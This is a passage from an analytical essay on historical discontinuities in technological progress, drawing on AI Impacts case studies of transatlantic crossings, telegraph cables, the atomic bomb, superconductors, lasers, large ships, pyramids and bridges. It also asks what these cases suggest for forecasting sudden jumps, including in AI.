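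To get a date from this calculation, the observer would have needed a series of rocket speeds through the early 1950s, including Soviet ones that Western analysts could see only in part. Knowing about the missile was not enough either. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Air Force Got the ICBM* describes American Air Force leaders of the 1940s who recognised the missile's potential but saw it as a challenge to the crewed bomber and insisted that missiles would only supplement aircraft.

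### The telegraph cables of 1858 and 1866

Telegraphs worked on land before anyone laid a cable across the Atlantic, and their signals travelled much faster than ships. They could not set a transatlantic speed record until engineers could send a readable signal through a long enough underwater cable. Engineers started with shorter cables, including one laid in 1856 across Canada's Cabot Strait that became the first link in the transatlantic system (Widdicombe, 2025).

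The transatlantic telegraph cable of August 1858 barely worked. Queen Victoria's 98-word message to President James Buchanan took 16 hours, and his 149-word reply took 10, according to Conversable Economist's *When Information Flows Became Fast* (2018). Transmission was slow partly because the signals were so weak that operators had to confirm and repeat them. One engineer tried a higher voltage, which destroyed the insulation after about 400 messages.

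AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* somewhat arbitrarily uses a message of 140 characters, or about 25 words. At the Queen's rate of six words an hour, the cable would take about four hours to send it, equivalent to a ship travelling at 455 knots. The fastest steamships managed about 14 knots and were gaining 0.21 a year, so even this poor cable was 2,085 years ahead of the trend. That result depends heavily on the message length. A ship was faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words at the Queen's rate, or over 3,000 at Buchanan's.

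The cable that the *Great Eastern* laid in 1866 carried the same short message in a few minutes, a speed equivalent to about 35,000 knots. AI Impacts measures this as a smaller jump, 1,335 years ahead of trend, only because the 1858 cable had already made the trend much steeper. At the steamships' rate of progress, the 1866 cable would have been more than 160,000 years early.

It is doubtful that a threshold caused these two jumps. One check is to imagine the same technology without the minimum requirement. An aeroplane with unlimited range would have been slightly faster than the ships in about 1903. Rockets would have entered the payload record as soon as they were faster than aircraft. But if the first land telegraphs could have reached across the ocean, they would have beaten ships by an enormous margin immediately. The distance requirement delayed the telegraph's jump but did not create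 it. Most of the jump's size came from the difference in speed between an electrical signal and a steamship.

In 1857, forecasters could easily foresee that a working cable would transform short messages, and after 1858 they had a precedent. To predict the date, they would also have needed tests of signal strength and insulation over a comparable length of cable, and some idea of who would pay. The entrepreneur Cyrus Field led five attempts between 1857 and 1866. Grace attributes most of the eight-year gap between the two working cables to a lack of support. Field could not raise the money to try again until 1864, and the 1865 cable snapped after more than a thousand miles. A curve of telegraph performance would not have shown these technical and funding problems.

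### Minimum requirements passed without a large jump

Radio also had to span the Atlantic before it could compete with cables there. But AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) concludes that radio probably caused no discontinuity in message speed, presumably because cables were already so fast that little was left to gain. The total capacity of transatlantic cables also grew smoothly from 1956 to 2018, even though builders switched from copper to optical fibre in the 1980s and the fibre had to work over the same distance.

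Concorde, the supersonic airliner, shows that the size of a jump, measured in years of progress, depends on how fast the incumbent technology was improving. Pilots had flown faster than sound since 1947, but AI Impacts found no supersonic Atlantic crossing before Concorde's in 1973. At 1,035 knots, it more than doubled the previous record of 486, set in 1958. Yet this was only 19 years ahead of the trend, because the record had been rising by about 16 knots a year. At the rate ocean liners had improved, the same gain would have equaled nearly 2,500 years of progress.

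Nobody has counted how many technologies pass a minimum requirement without disturbing a trend. Grace suggested the pattern after looking at the aeroplane and the missile, but left open whether it is common and whether it is the right way to describe what happened. The historical sample is also narrow, because four of the ten large, robust jumps come from records for crossing the Atlantic. Defining a metric by an ocean crossing builds in a minimum range. The AI Impacts researchers expected transatlantic message speed to be jumpier than message speed in general, because it excludes methods that work only on land or over short distances.

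Looking for thresholds after the fact is also unreliable, because almost every technology has to meet requirements for range, payload, reliability and price, and it will often have met one of them shortly before any given jump. Even in the Atlantic cases, the date the threshold was passed depends on which requirement the analyst picks. The Vimy set the 1919 payload record, but Vickers had replaced its bomb racks with extra petrol tanks for the crossing, so it probably couldn't have delivered much of a payload. Aeroplanes took another two decades to become practical for commercial crossings, and by then airships had been carrying paying passengers over the North Atlantic for years. The R-7 flew in 1957 but became operational only in 1959. It was slow to launch, its sites were too large to hide from American spy planes, and better designs soon replaced it, according to New Space Economy.

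The explanation is most convincing when the requirement is part of the metric's definition and the challenger was visibly ahead, and still improving, before it qualified. The critical mass of a nuclear weapon fails on the second point, since no weaker nuclear explosives were improving beforehand. An analyst can make both checks before a challenger qualifies, but they don't always predict a jump. The R34 averaged about 24 knots, so anyone who had put its speed into the formula before it left would have expected the ships to keep their record.

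## Jumps that rested on a new physical mechanism

Physics sets a ceiling on every way of doing something. Chemical explosives release energy by rearranging the electrons that bind atoms together, so chemists could improve their recipes for centuries without getting past the energy in those bonds. Nuclear explosives split the nuclei of atoms, which a much stronger force holds together. Grace (2015), in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, compares the energy that different materials store:

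| Material | Energy per kilogram (megajoules) |
|---|---|
| Gunpowder | 3 |
| TNT | 4.6 |
| Compressed hydrogen | 142 |
| Tritium, from radioactive decay | 583,529 |
| Uranium, from fission | 80,620,000 |

In this table, the weakest nuclear store of energy holds more than 1,000 times as much per kilogram as the best chemical one. The first nuclear explosive, the bomb of 1945, fell in the middle of this gap because only about one of its 4,700 kilograms underwent fission. It released about 21,000 megajoules per kilogram, 4,500 times as much as TNT.

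A new physical mechanism raises the limit on performance, but the size of the jump depends on how much better the first working version performs than the best older technology. If the two perform about equally, progress speeds up without a sudden jump.

### The atomic bomb

Explosives are usually compared by relative effectiveness, the mass of TNT that would do the same work as one kilogram of the explosive. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that the atomic bomb arrived about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in this measure, or more than 3,000 years ahead if gunpowder, the earliest data point, is excluded. Both figures slightly understate the jump, because the bomb's weight includes its casing and the chemical explosives' weights don't.

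Grace's 2020 survey lists four features of the bomb that might explain the jump: a new phenomenon, massive spending, late understanding and a mechanism with a threshold. They are easier to separate if we ask whether each affected the size of the jump or only its date.

Only the new phenomenon can explain a factor of 4,500, because no chemical programme, however well funded, could have come near it. Compressed hydrogen holds about 31 times as much energy per kilogram as TNT, and that figure leaves out the weight of the oxygen it burns.

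The spending mostly affected when the bomb was built. The Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built it, cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. Grace reports that around half of this went on enriching uranium by several methods in parallel, and that other countries later built bombs for much less. A cheaper programme would probably have produced a similar weapon some years later. Since the old trend was almost flat, even a fifty-year delay would have shortened the 7,000-year jump by only about fifty years.

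Late understanding shortened the warning people had of nuclear weapons. Physicists mostly came to believe in the possibility of a bomb from about 1939, when it was already worth building at enormous expense. Grace argues that if people had known about nuclear reactions for hundreds of years and put a little effort into weapons each year, they would still have gone, at some point, from having no nuclear weapons to having powerful ones.

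The critical mass is harder to classify. It may have set a minimum yield for the first bomb, but there were no weaker nuclear explosives gradually improving toward it.

People also confuse the jump in weapons with the sudden start of a chain reaction, which Grace points out is a different discontinuity. Fissile material does very little until it reaches critical mass, and then reacts much faster than the people assembling it can respond. Writers often mean this sudden reaction when they compare AI with nuclear weapons. But it happens inside one device, whereas a technology trend compares the best device of one year with the best of the next. Older explosives also relied on chain reactions and went off all at once, yet they improved slowly for a millennium.

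The atomic bomb made no clear jump in cost. In 2014 dollars, AI Impacts estimates that an early bomb cost about $16,800 to make per ton of TNT equivalent. TNT itself cost about $10,500 a ton, and the same explosive power from ammonium nitrate cost about $5,600. Spreading the whole cost of the Manhattan Project over the first nine bombs raises the nuclear figure to $111,000. These numbers are rough, the conventional prices cover only the explosive material, and there is too little price history to fit a trend.

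*Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* (Grace, 2015) considers the theory that people carry out each project as soon as it is worth the money. If so, nothing should ever become a great bargain overnight, and abrupt progress should be possible only at great expense. The atomic bomb seems to fit this pattern, but not for the reason the theory gives. A few years earlier, even physicists generally thought such a weapon impossible, so nobody had put off building one because of its price.

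A simpler explanation is that nuclear physics determines how much energy a kilogram can hold, while the price of a bomb in 1945 depended on the factories that produced fissile material. We should expect a new mechanism to break trends in the metrics that its physics directly governs, and perhaps in no others. Grace mentions one possible exception, the cost of delivering an explosion, which may have fallen abruptly even if the cost of the explosive did not. A nuclear weapon needs one aircraft, whereas 20,000 tons of TNT would have needed about 2,000 bomber loads of ten tons each.

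### Superconductors after 1986

The record for the warmest superconductor moved slowly for 75 years and then leapt. These are some of the main records at ordinary pressure:

| Year | Material | Highest temperature (K) |
|---|---|---|
| 1911 | Mercury | 4.2 |
| 1974 | Nb3Ge | 23.2 |
| 1986 | LaBaCuO4, the first cuprate | 35 |
| 1987 | YBa2Cu3O7 | 93 |
| 1993 | HgBa2Ca2Cu3O8+δ | 133 |
| 2026 | The same compound, after a pressure quench | 151 |

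Cuprates are ceramics that contain copper and oxygen, and the earlier record-holders had been metals and alloys. From 1911 to 1974 the record rose by about 0.3 K a year. The first cuprate added almost 12 K, or about 39 years of progress in 12, which is close to the 26-year discontinuity in AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature*. Including that point raises the average since 1911 to 0.41 K a year. YBa2Cu3O7 then added 58 K in about a year:

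58 ÷ 0.41 − 1 ≈ 140 years

The large jump therefore came from the second cuprate. Grace describes the first cuprate as surprising mainly for theoretical reasons, and wonders whether there was a good reason that the least surprising cuprate was discovered first.

The field also became crowded between the two discoveries. Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller found the first cuprate at IBM's Zurich laboratory when few people were looking for superconductors among oxides. By the end of 1986, groups in Tokyo, in Houston, at Bell Labs and elsewhere were trying to improve on it, and researchers in Houston and Alabama reached 93 K early in 1987. Physics Today's *The Tc to Beat is 125 K* (1988) describes a worldwide community that had reported three or perhaps four new oxide superconductors above 80 K since January of that year.

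The larger jump came after many groups had joined the search, which fits poorly with the theory that competition smooths progress. One defence is that those groups had been working for only months. Another is that there was no obvious series of slightly worse compounds to find first. The Houston group had noticed that squeezing the first cuprate raised its superconducting temperature, so they tried to imitate the pressure by replacing lanthanum with yttrium, whose atoms are smaller. This produced a different crystal structure and a far higher superconducting temperature than any they had started from. Later increases, to 105, 125 and 133 K, were smaller.

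The cuprates are a less clear case of a new physical mechanism than the bomb. In ordinary superconductors, vibrations of the crystal bind electrons into pairs. Most physicists think something else does this in cuprates, but they have not agreed on what. The cuprates exceeded the limit of about 30 K that physicists believed applied to the old mechanism, but that limit turned out to be wrong. Hydrogen-rich compounds, in which vibrations are thought to do the pairing, have since superconducted at much higher temperatures under enormous pressure. *Ambient-pressure 151-K superconductivity in HgBa2Ca2Cu3O8+δ via pressure quench* (Deng, Habamahoro and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of up to 260 K for a lanthanum hydride in 2019, and *Room-Temperature Superconductivity at 298 K in Ternary La-Sc-H System at High-pressure Conditions* (2025) reports 298 K, about 25°C.

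High-pressure materials also make the change in growth rate harder to interpret. AI Impacts reports that the yearly gain in the record superconducting temperature rose from 0.41 K to 5.7 K with YBa2Cu3O7, but the data behind the second figure run to 2015 and include a hydrogen sulphide that superconducts only under high pressure. At ordinary pressure, the record rose by 14 K a year from 1986 to 1993, then stayed the same for more than thirty years.

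Deng and colleagues ended the plateau by squeezing the 1993 compound between diamonds, cooling it and quickly releasing the pressure. When they released it from 26 gigapascals at 77 K, the material stayed superconducting up to 139 K. Releasing it at 4.2 K preserved more of the effect, and their best reproducible result was 151 K, from a sample that had superconducted up to 158 K under pressure. Argonne National Laboratory's *Superconducting temperature record set at ordinary pressures* explains that a fast release traps the atoms in a temporary arrangement full of small defects, which seem to stabilise the superconducting state. That state is fragile, and warming one sample to room temperature lowered its transition temperature from 147 K to 143 K.

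This 18 K gain came about 11 years earlier than the old rate of 0.41 K a year would predict, and about 30 years later than a rate of 5.7 K a year would predict. Researchers had known since 1994 that a higher temperature was possible, because the same compound reached 164 K under pressure that year, but nobody had a way to keep the gain after releasing the pressure.

### The argon flash and the laser

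In the history of bright light, the apparent jump came when engineers pushed an old mechanism harder, and the new mechanism arrived without a jump. This is the opposite of what we would expect if new mechanisms caused jumps.

The sun, flames and filaments shine because they are hot. The argon flash, which Manhattan Project scientists developed in 1943 to photograph implosions, worked the same way. They surrounded a high explosive with argon, and the shock wave heated the gas to about 25,000 K. Explosives, arc lamps and flash tubes had previously reached 4,000 to 5,000 K. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in light intensity* estimates that the flash came about 1,000 years ahead of the previous trend, although it used no fundamentally new physics.

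The estimate of a thousand years is doubtful, and Grace judged the discontinuity not robust. The long trend starts with a burning glass in 424 BC, whose brightness AI Impacts had to infer from what it takes to light a fire. The trend implies growth of 0.25% to 0.4% a year, so a thousand years of progress would increase brightness only about 12 to 54 times. Korzekwa, who collected the data, estimates that brightness doubled about every ten years on average between 1800 and 1945. At that rate, the same gain would take 36 to 58 years, and the flash would have been about 30 to 50 years early. That is probably too low, since the 1800 to 1945 average includes the flash itself. But with estimates ranging from decades to a thousand years, the flash is poor evidence for any theory of large jumps. Part of the jump may also belong to the mercury arc lamp of 1936. AI Impacts believes arc lamps had been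 improving gradually since about 1800, but did not investigate thoroughly. If they had not, the 1936 lamp would itself be a large discontinuity.

Lasers use a different mechanism. They store energy by lifting electrons in a material to higher energy levels, then use that energy to amplify light passing through the material. This lets the beam become extremely intense without the source becoming extremely hot. The best lasers now produce light about 10^16 times as intense as an argon flash.

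The first laser, in 1960, nevertheless caused no discontinuity of ten years or more. AI Impacts measured it against the steep trend that the arc lamp and argon flash had just set, which made a discontinuity harder to show. Korzekwa notes that the laser's spot was too dim to photograph for publication. Progress then sped up, and for the next fifteen years or so the record for peak intensity doubled every four to six months, depending on which of AI Impacts' estimates one uses. Hardly anyone was trying to maximise peak intensity when the argon flash or the laser appeared, so this neglect could also explain any jump the flash made.

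### Fibre, transistors and penicillin

Optical fibre replaced electrical signals in copper with pulses of light in glass. AI Impacts measured progress by multiplying the amount of data a system can carry by the distance it can carry it, and found no jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate between 1840 and 2015. Korzekwa estimates that this measure doubled every six years before fibre and every two years afterwards. He is unsure whether fibre caused the change, because a single accelerating curve also fits the whole period.

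Glass fibre in the mid-1960s lost about 99% of the light every 20 metres, and it took years of work on the purity of the glass before fibre could compete with copper over useful distances. Telephone companies had no reason to install it before then, so when fibre first appeared in the record, it was only slightly better than copper.

The MOSFET, the kind of transistor in nearly all modern chips, is a weaker counterexample because AI Impacts did not make a case study of it. It controls current with an electric field, whereas earlier bipolar transistors control it with a smaller current. Mohamed Atalla and Dawon Kahng built the first MOSFET at Bell Labs around 1959. Early MOSFETs were slow and unreliable, and fast computers kept using bipolar transistors for many years. The evidence that the switch broke no trend is mostly that computer hardware in general improved smoothly, which could hide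 a jump in some narrower property of transistors.

Penicillin attacks bacteria differently from the arsenic drugs that doctors had previously used against syphilis. AI Impacts' *Penicillin and historic syphilis trends* (2020) looked for a jump in several places. American deaths from syphilis fell quickly in the 1940s, but the largest departure from trend amounted to only five years of progress. It came around 1940, before penicillin was widely available. Two years later, the United States had still produced only enough to treat ten people.

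Penicillin's advantage over arsenic and bismuth, the older treatment for syphilis, was that patients were more likely to finish it. The older course took about a year and could poison the patient, so perhaps only a quarter of patients received a curative dose. Penicillin took about eight days. Among patients who finished treatment, doctors reported cure rates above 90% for arsenic and bismuth and about 85% for early penicillin, though AI Impacts did not check that both figures use the same definition of success. If nearly everyone finished penicillin, the share of all patients starting treatment who were cured rose from about 23% to about 85%.

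This looks like a real leap, though AI Impacts had no long data series for the quantity. It may still not have been a discontinuity. In 1910 the arsenic drug Salvarsan began to replace mercury treatment, which could last years, killed many patients and may not have worked. Anyone extending that trend into the 1940s would have expected another big improvement.

Large jumps do not require new mechanisms. The pyramid of Djoser, the *Great Eastern*, the Paris Gun and the George Washington Bridge all relied on physical effects that people had already used for the same purposes. Discoveries are also much more common than jumps. Grace looked over a list of major scientific advances and counted about 70 from the twentieth century on the scale of fission or high-temperature superconductivity, though probably far fewer immediately gave people a new capability.

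### Why first versions are usually poor

Korzekwa explains most of these counterexamples by arguing that the first version of a new technology is almost always terrible. The first steam-powered ship to cross the Atlantic was slower than a fast sailing ship. The earliest equipment for purifying penicillin yielded too little of the drug, and the first person treated with it died. Each extra requirement makes an engineering problem harder, so engineers trying to make something work at all will sacrifice everything else. Theodore Maiman built the first laser while his competitors were working on designs with clearer practical uses.

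Land speed records fit the same pattern: jet-propelled cars took them over without a large jump. Grace guesses that people know roughly what the current technology can do, and introduce a new one as soon as they can make it work at all, without waiting until it works well.

Korzekwa is cautious about the pattern. The examples come mostly from technologies that people had suggested as possible discontinuities, and Korzekwa gives roughly even odds that at least one of the essay's four proposed patterns is mostly wrong. The pattern is also somewhat circular, since one can usually find an earlier, worse device and call that the first version. For forecasting, the first version that matters is the earliest one that the metric would count.

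The first nuclear weapon is the clearest exception Korzekwa knows of. The Manhattan Project had to produce a useful weapon quickly, in secret and with extremely scarce material, so its engineers solved many practical problems before they tested anything. Korzekwa thinks that without these constraints they would probably have built at least one test device first, and that it would most likely have been useless as a weapon.

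The main objection is that physics allowed no weak bomb. A nuclear explosion needs enough neutrons to hit other nuclei, and below the critical mass this doesn't happen. Grace concluded in 2015 that feeble nuclear weapons were "basically out". The first commenter on that essay disagreed. A bomb made with reactor-grade plutonium will fizzle, yielding less than a kiloton, because the chain reaction starts too early and blows the device apart before it has released much energy. After its first atomic bombs, the United States also built the Davy Crockett, which had a yield of only about 10 tons of TNT.

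A nuclear bomb can be weak compared with other nuclear bombs and still be far more powerful than its weight in TNT. The Davy Crockett's warhead weighed about 23 kg and was more than 400 times as powerful as its weight in TNT. If the 4,700 kg bomb of 1945 had fizzled at half a kiloton, it would still have been about 100 times as powerful as its weight in TNT, which is about 2,800 years ahead of the trend at two doublings per thousand years. Its yield would have had to fall to about nine tons for it to be no better than the same weight of the best chemical explosive.

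Korzekwa's useless test device could instead have been too heavy for any aircraft to carry. But a device with the full 21-kiloton yield would have had to weigh more than 10,000 tonnes to stay on the old trend. Scarcity and secrecy may explain why the first bomb was 4,500 times as powerful as TNT by weight rather than 100 times, but they aren't needed to explain why the jump was large.

Nuclear energy did have a weak first version, but it wasn't an explosive. In December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago produced the first self-sustaining chain reaction, which initially ran at about half a watt.

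### When science gives a warning

A new mechanism is sometimes easier to foresee than other causes of a jump, because scientists may understand the physics long before engineers can use it. The historian Edward Constant called one such warning a "presumptive anomaly" in *The Origins of the Turbojet Revolution* (1980). In a presumptive anomaly, science implies that an established technology will fail under some future conditions, or that a radically different one will do much better, even though the established technology still works well.

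Constant's main example is the jet engine. In the 1920s, aircraft with propellers were still getting faster every few years, but aerodynamic theory implied that this could not go on. The tip of a propeller moves forward with the aircraft and also around in a circle. A three-metre propeller turning 1,400 times a minute has a rotational tip speed of about 220 metres a second. If the aircraft flies at 200 metres a second, or about 450 mph, the total speed of the tip is:

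√(220² + 200²) ≈ 297 metres a second

At high altitude, a propeller's tips can reach about the speed of sound, where shock waves begin to ruin its efficiency. Designers could delay the problem with slower or smaller propellers, but not indefinitely. The same aerodynamic theory suggested that engineers could build much more efficient compressors and turbines. Frank Whittle, then a Royal Air Force cadet, wrote about flight at 500 mph in 1928 and patented a jet engine design soon afterwards.

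The warning was correct, and jets replaced propellers in fast aircraft, but their arrival caused no discontinuity in the speed record. The last piston-engined record before the war was 469 mph, in April 1939, and a jet raised the official record to 606 mph in November 1945. AI Impacts gives a trend of 16 mph a year for the period before 1956, so the jet record came only about two years early. The first jet aircraft, which flew in August 1939, was slower than the piston-engined record-holder. People could predict from the presumptive anomaly which engine would win, but they would have been wrong to predict a jump in the speed record.

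The potential of a new physical mechanism can also go unnoticed for decades. Albert Einstein described the basic process behind the laser in 1917, and Charles Townes, one of the laser's inventors, thought someone could perhaps have built one by 1930. According to AI Impacts, Townes and his colleagues expected the laser to be very powerful, which they could predict with fairly simple calculations. A forecaster who knew the physics would have had a good idea of the laser's maximum power but almost no idea when someone would build it.

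For the atomic bomb, the upper limit on energy was known even earlier. In 1903, Ernest Rutherford and Frederick Soddy calculated that radioactive change releases at least 20,000 times, and possibly a million times, as much energy as any chemical change. But nobody knew how to release that energy quickly, and thirty years later Rutherford still dismissed atomic power as "moonshine".

The discovery of fission made a much better forecast possible, because physicists could then estimate how powerful a first bomb would be. In March 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that a bomb containing five kilograms of uranium-235 would explode with the force of several thousand tons of dynamite. They badly underestimated how much uranium a bomb would need, but they were right that even the first one would be far more powerful than any chemical explosive. Their memorandum was secret, so anyone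 relying on published work would have had to redo the calculation.

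## Jumps where few had been trying, or where spending rose suddenly

Four of the ten large, robust jumps came from making something familiar much bigger: a gun, a ship, a tomb and a bridge. The usual explanation is that people could have built these things earlier, but nobody wanted them enough to pay for them. To test this, we need to know how many people were trying to improve the metric, how much they had spent, what rivals they had, and whether the builders knew something new or just had more money.

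### The Paris Gun

In late 1916 Professor Rausenberger, technical manager of the arms maker Krupp, offered General Ludendorff a gun that could fire a 100 kg shell 100 km. According to *Back to the Drawing Board* (Porter, 2021), the project won approval on condition that the gun was ready for production within 14 months. The shell had to leave the barrel at 1,500 metres a second, which no gun had achieved. To save time, the engineers started from surplus naval guns. In March 1918 the German army began shelling Paris from about 120 km away.

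The Paris Gun's altitude record was a by-product of its long range. Without air resistance, a shell fired at 45 degrees would climb to a quarter of its range, so a gun that reached 130 km at that angle would send its shells more than 30 km up. The Paris Gun fired more steeply, and AI Impacts' *Historic trends in altitude* (2018) gives its shells' maximum height as 42.3 km.

Grace puts the previous record at around one mile, also set by a German gun. That can't be right, because a hydrogen balloon had reached 2,700 metres in 1783 and another balloon had reached 7,280 metres by 1803. AI Impacts' calculation uses a height of about 17 km for a German naval gun of 1914 called Max. That is ten and a half miles, so "one mile" may be a slip for ten. The record had risen by about 110 metres a year since 1783, which gives:

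(42,300 − 17,000) ÷ 110 − 4 ≈ 226 years

Apart from rounding, this is the published figure of 227.

The historical record may be incomplete. AI Impacts searched for earlier guns, found only Max, and thinks it could have missed some from between 1900 and 1918, though probably not enough to remove the jump. The main list it used may also omit some unmanned balloons, which meteorologists were already using to send instruments into the stratosphere before the war. If one of those balloons had reached 30 km by 1914, the Paris Gun would have been only about 55 years early.

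Hardly anyone seems to have pursued height for its own sake. AI Impacts' best candidate for the altitude record in the centuries before ballooning is debris from a gunpowder store that blew up in 1280. The Paris Gun was also a poor weapon by ordinary standards, because it fired a small payload, wore out its barrels quickly and could not reliably hit anything smaller than a city. The German army wanted it to frighten Parisians, and Grace suggests that such a gun had been feasible for some time but not worth building.

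The short deadline and the reused naval guns support that suggestion, but the record muzzle velocity shows that the engineers still had a problem to solve. AI Impacts gives no cost for the gun and mentions no rival project.

A neglected metric can jump because of earlier work on something else. In the discussion *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals) that would make them much better at accumulating culture?*, AI alignment researcher Rohin Shah draws an analogy to a student who studies physics for years and then takes up abstract algebra. The practice with physics makes the algebra much easier to learn, so anyone measuring only algebra would see a sharp jump that measurements of physics would not show. Shah says it would be odd to call the late start an oversight, because the student had been trying to learn physics.

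Krupp's engineers had likewise spent years making better guns before anyone asked them for one that could shell a city 75 miles away. A lack of earlier attempts at extreme range wouldn't have been enough to produce the jump. If nobody had been developing large guns for other purposes, the first attempt would probably have gone badly.

### The Great Eastern

The *Great Eastern* displaced 32,160 tons, compared with about 6,000 for the largest British warship of 1855. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* uses warships for the earlier trend because it has no long-run data on ships in general. Warships seem a fair substitute, since the largest ship of any kind in 1855, the liner *Persia*, was only about 4% bigger than the largest warship by the standard measure of cargo capacity. Warships had grown by about 0.4% a year since 1637, and at that rate a fivefold increase would have taken about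 four centuries.

The hyperbolic trend in cargo capacity is a bad reason to call the *Great Eastern* unsurprising. It makes the ship only 11 years early, but it also predicts infinitely large ships by 1869, so no ship launched in 1858 could have been more than 11 years early, whatever its size. Real ships soon fell far behind the trend. A longer ship did not appear until 1899, nor one with a greater gross tonnage until 1901.

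Nuño Sempere gives a third figure, 41 years, in *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*. The figure differs partly because Sempere measures length, and a ship of the same shape only has to be 1.7 times as long to weigh five times as much. Sempere also counts how long the record stood, whereas AI Impacts compares the ship with the earlier trend.

Some people had already been trying to build big ships. AI Impacts explains that big ships had an advantage in naval battles because they were harder to sink and carried more guns. The Royal Navy therefore had a reason to build larger ships for two centuries, though money was sometimes short and wood was too weak for very long hulls. Even the biggest wooden warships were under about 340 feet long and needed internal iron straps to hold them together.

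Iron removed that limit, but it was no longer new. The same designer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, had already used it for the *Great Britain*, which Maritime History of the Great Lakes treats as the first successful iron ship for long voyages. Maritime History dates the ship to 1840, while The Great Ocean Liners' *The Evolution of Size* gives 1845. By either date, shipbuilders had been able to build large iron hulls for more than a decade.

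We can roughly judge how much iron contributed from the navy's first iron-hulled armoured ship, the *Warrior* of 1860. It had less than one and a half times the capacity of the largest earlier warship, and about a quarter that of the *Great Eastern*. Iron probably made it possible for ships to grow in those years, but most of the *Great Eastern*'s extra size came from a decision by Brunel and the ship's backers.

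The Great Eastern was designed to carry 4,000 passengers from England to Australia without refuelling. There were never enough passengers for the eastern route, according to the historian Angus Buchanan, whom Grace cites, so the owners put the ship on the Atlantic, where it couldn't compete with similar ships already in service. The company expected the first American voyage to bring in $700,000, but it brought in $120,000. When a rock tore an 83-foot gash in the outer hull, no American dry dock was big enough to repair it. The owners sold the ship in 1864, after years of losses. AI Impacts does not give its construction cost, which would be the most useful number for judging how much of the jump came from higher spending.

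The revenue forecast suggests that the backers cared about profit but were too optimistic. This matters for the argument that competition smooths progress, because the most optimistic backer decides how big the biggest ship is, and having more potential backers makes it more likely that one will badly overestimate the market.

Sempere thinks competition between liner companies prevented another discontinuity after the *Great Eastern*, even though ships kept growing. The tonnages fit that account. The Great Ocean Liners lists the *City of Paris* of 1889 at 10,499 gross tons, the *Kaiser Wilhelm der Grosse* of 1897 at 14,349 and the *Mauretania* of 1907 at 31,938, compared with 18,915 for the *Great Eastern*. But the later companies had also seen one giant ship fail, which gave them good reason to be cautious with or without competitors.

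### The Pyramid of Djoser

In AI Impacts' *Historic trends in structure heights* (2018), the record for the tallest structure rises from 5 metres around 10,000 BC to 13 metres around 4000 BC. The next entry is the pyramid of Djoser, at 62.5 metres, around 2650 BC. On an exponential trend:

6,000 × ln(62.5/13) ÷ ln(13/5) − 1,350 ≈ 8,500 years

AI Impacts rounds this to about 9,000 years. The figure depends on very little data, and Grace has doubts about the 13-metre record, which is the height of a Mesopotamian platform. The platform supported a temple that was apparently about as tall again. If the record should be 26 metres, the pyramid was about 1,800 years early, which is still a large jump but only about a fifth of the original estimate.

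Djoser's pyramid was the first colossal stone structure in Egypt, so its builders may have learned something new about working in stone. They also needed far more material than earlier builders, because a solid structure 4.8 times as tall has about 110 times the volume if its shape stays the same. A ruler who can command enough labour to build it can break a height record even if each labourer builds no more than before.

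AI Impacts took its heights from Wikipedia lists, which don't show how many workers earlier rulers employed or whether any of them wanted a tall monument, so it's unclear from this evidence how neglected height was before Djoser.

The later record suggests that height depended heavily on demand. Five successive record-breaking pyramids raised the maximum height to 146.5 metres in about a century. Then nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years, until Lincoln Cathedral in 1311, or anything more than 20% taller until the Eiffel Tower in 1889. Builders' knowledge is unlikely to have stood still for all that time.

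### The George Washington Bridge

The George Washington Bridge opened in 1931 with a main span of 3,501 feet. The previous record, set two years earlier, was 1,850 feet, and the record had been growing by about 12 feet a year since 1826. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in bridge span length* therefore puts the bridge 132 years ahead of the trend. The earlier trend is not clearly linear or exponential, but the bridge was a discontinuity under every linear trend the researchers tried.

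AI Impacts measured bridges by span rather than total length, partly because extra money can more easily buy more spans than longer ones. A record span should therefore be better evidence of technological progress than a record pyramid.

Many people had wanted to cross the Hudson at New York. Structure magazine's *Othmar Ammann's George Washington Bridge, NYC* describes many nineteenth-century proposals, mostly for heavy railway bridges. Planners considered road bridges from as early as 1906, at possible sites on 57th, 110th and 179th Streets, according to Bridges & Tunnels' *George Washington Bridge*. A bridge also faced competition from the ferries that already carried the traffic and from the Holland Tunnel, which opened in 1927.

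Cars made the bridge worth building because they created a great deal of new traffic and because a road bridge could be lighter than a railway bridge. New York and New Jersey had also founded a joint agency in 1921 that could finance the work and repay the debt from tolls. The projected cost was $55 million, but land was the largest item, so the total is a poor guide to how much of the money went into making the span longer.

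The engineers also had a better theory. Earlier long suspension bridges had decks about one-sixtieth as deep as the span, which would have meant a deck 58 feet deep over the Hudson. Othmar Ammann, the designer, made the deck about 10 feet deep, or 1/350 of the span. He relied on deflection theory, which implied that the weight of a long, heavy deck would keep the bridge steady. The French engineer Claude Navier had made the basic observation in 1823, but nobody had confirmed the theory at this scale. Leon Moisseiff, who designed the towers, didn't completely trust it and checked the calculations on a large model.

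Stronger wire also helped, though it is unclear how much. Structure magazine describes the wire as three times as strong as any used before, and a few lines later as 10% stronger than earlier wire. A 10% improvement could explain only a small part of a span nearly twice as long.

The width of the Hudson determined most of the bridge's length. Ammann placed the towers close to the two shores, and a span half as long would have needed another support in midstream. The river set a rough minimum for the span, as the Atlantic does for the range of a transatlantic aircraft. The bridge is a poor example of a neglected metric, because its size reflects a new theory, a new source of revenue and a wide river.

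### Modest gains on slow trends

The four jumps look less alike when measured by how many times the new record exceeded the old one:

| Advance | New record ÷ old record | Years early |
|---|---|---|
| George Washington Bridge | 1.9 | 132 |
| Paris Gun | 2.5 | 227 |
| Pyramid of Djoser | 4.8 | about 8,500 |
| *Great Eastern* | 5.3 | about 400 |
| Atomic bomb, for comparison | about 2,400 | about 7,000 |

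Djoser's pyramid is further ahead of its trend than the atomic bomb, although it was less than five times as tall as the previous record holder. This is because structure heights had taken about 4,400 years to double, and on a trend that slow, almost any serious attempt counts as a large discontinuity.

A metric that few people try to improve will probably rise slowly, so a gain of a given size represents more years of progress at the usual rate. It can therefore have more and larger discontinuities than a metric many people try to improve, even if its steps are no bigger as multiples of the old record. This complicates the claim that neglected metrics are especially prone to jumps.

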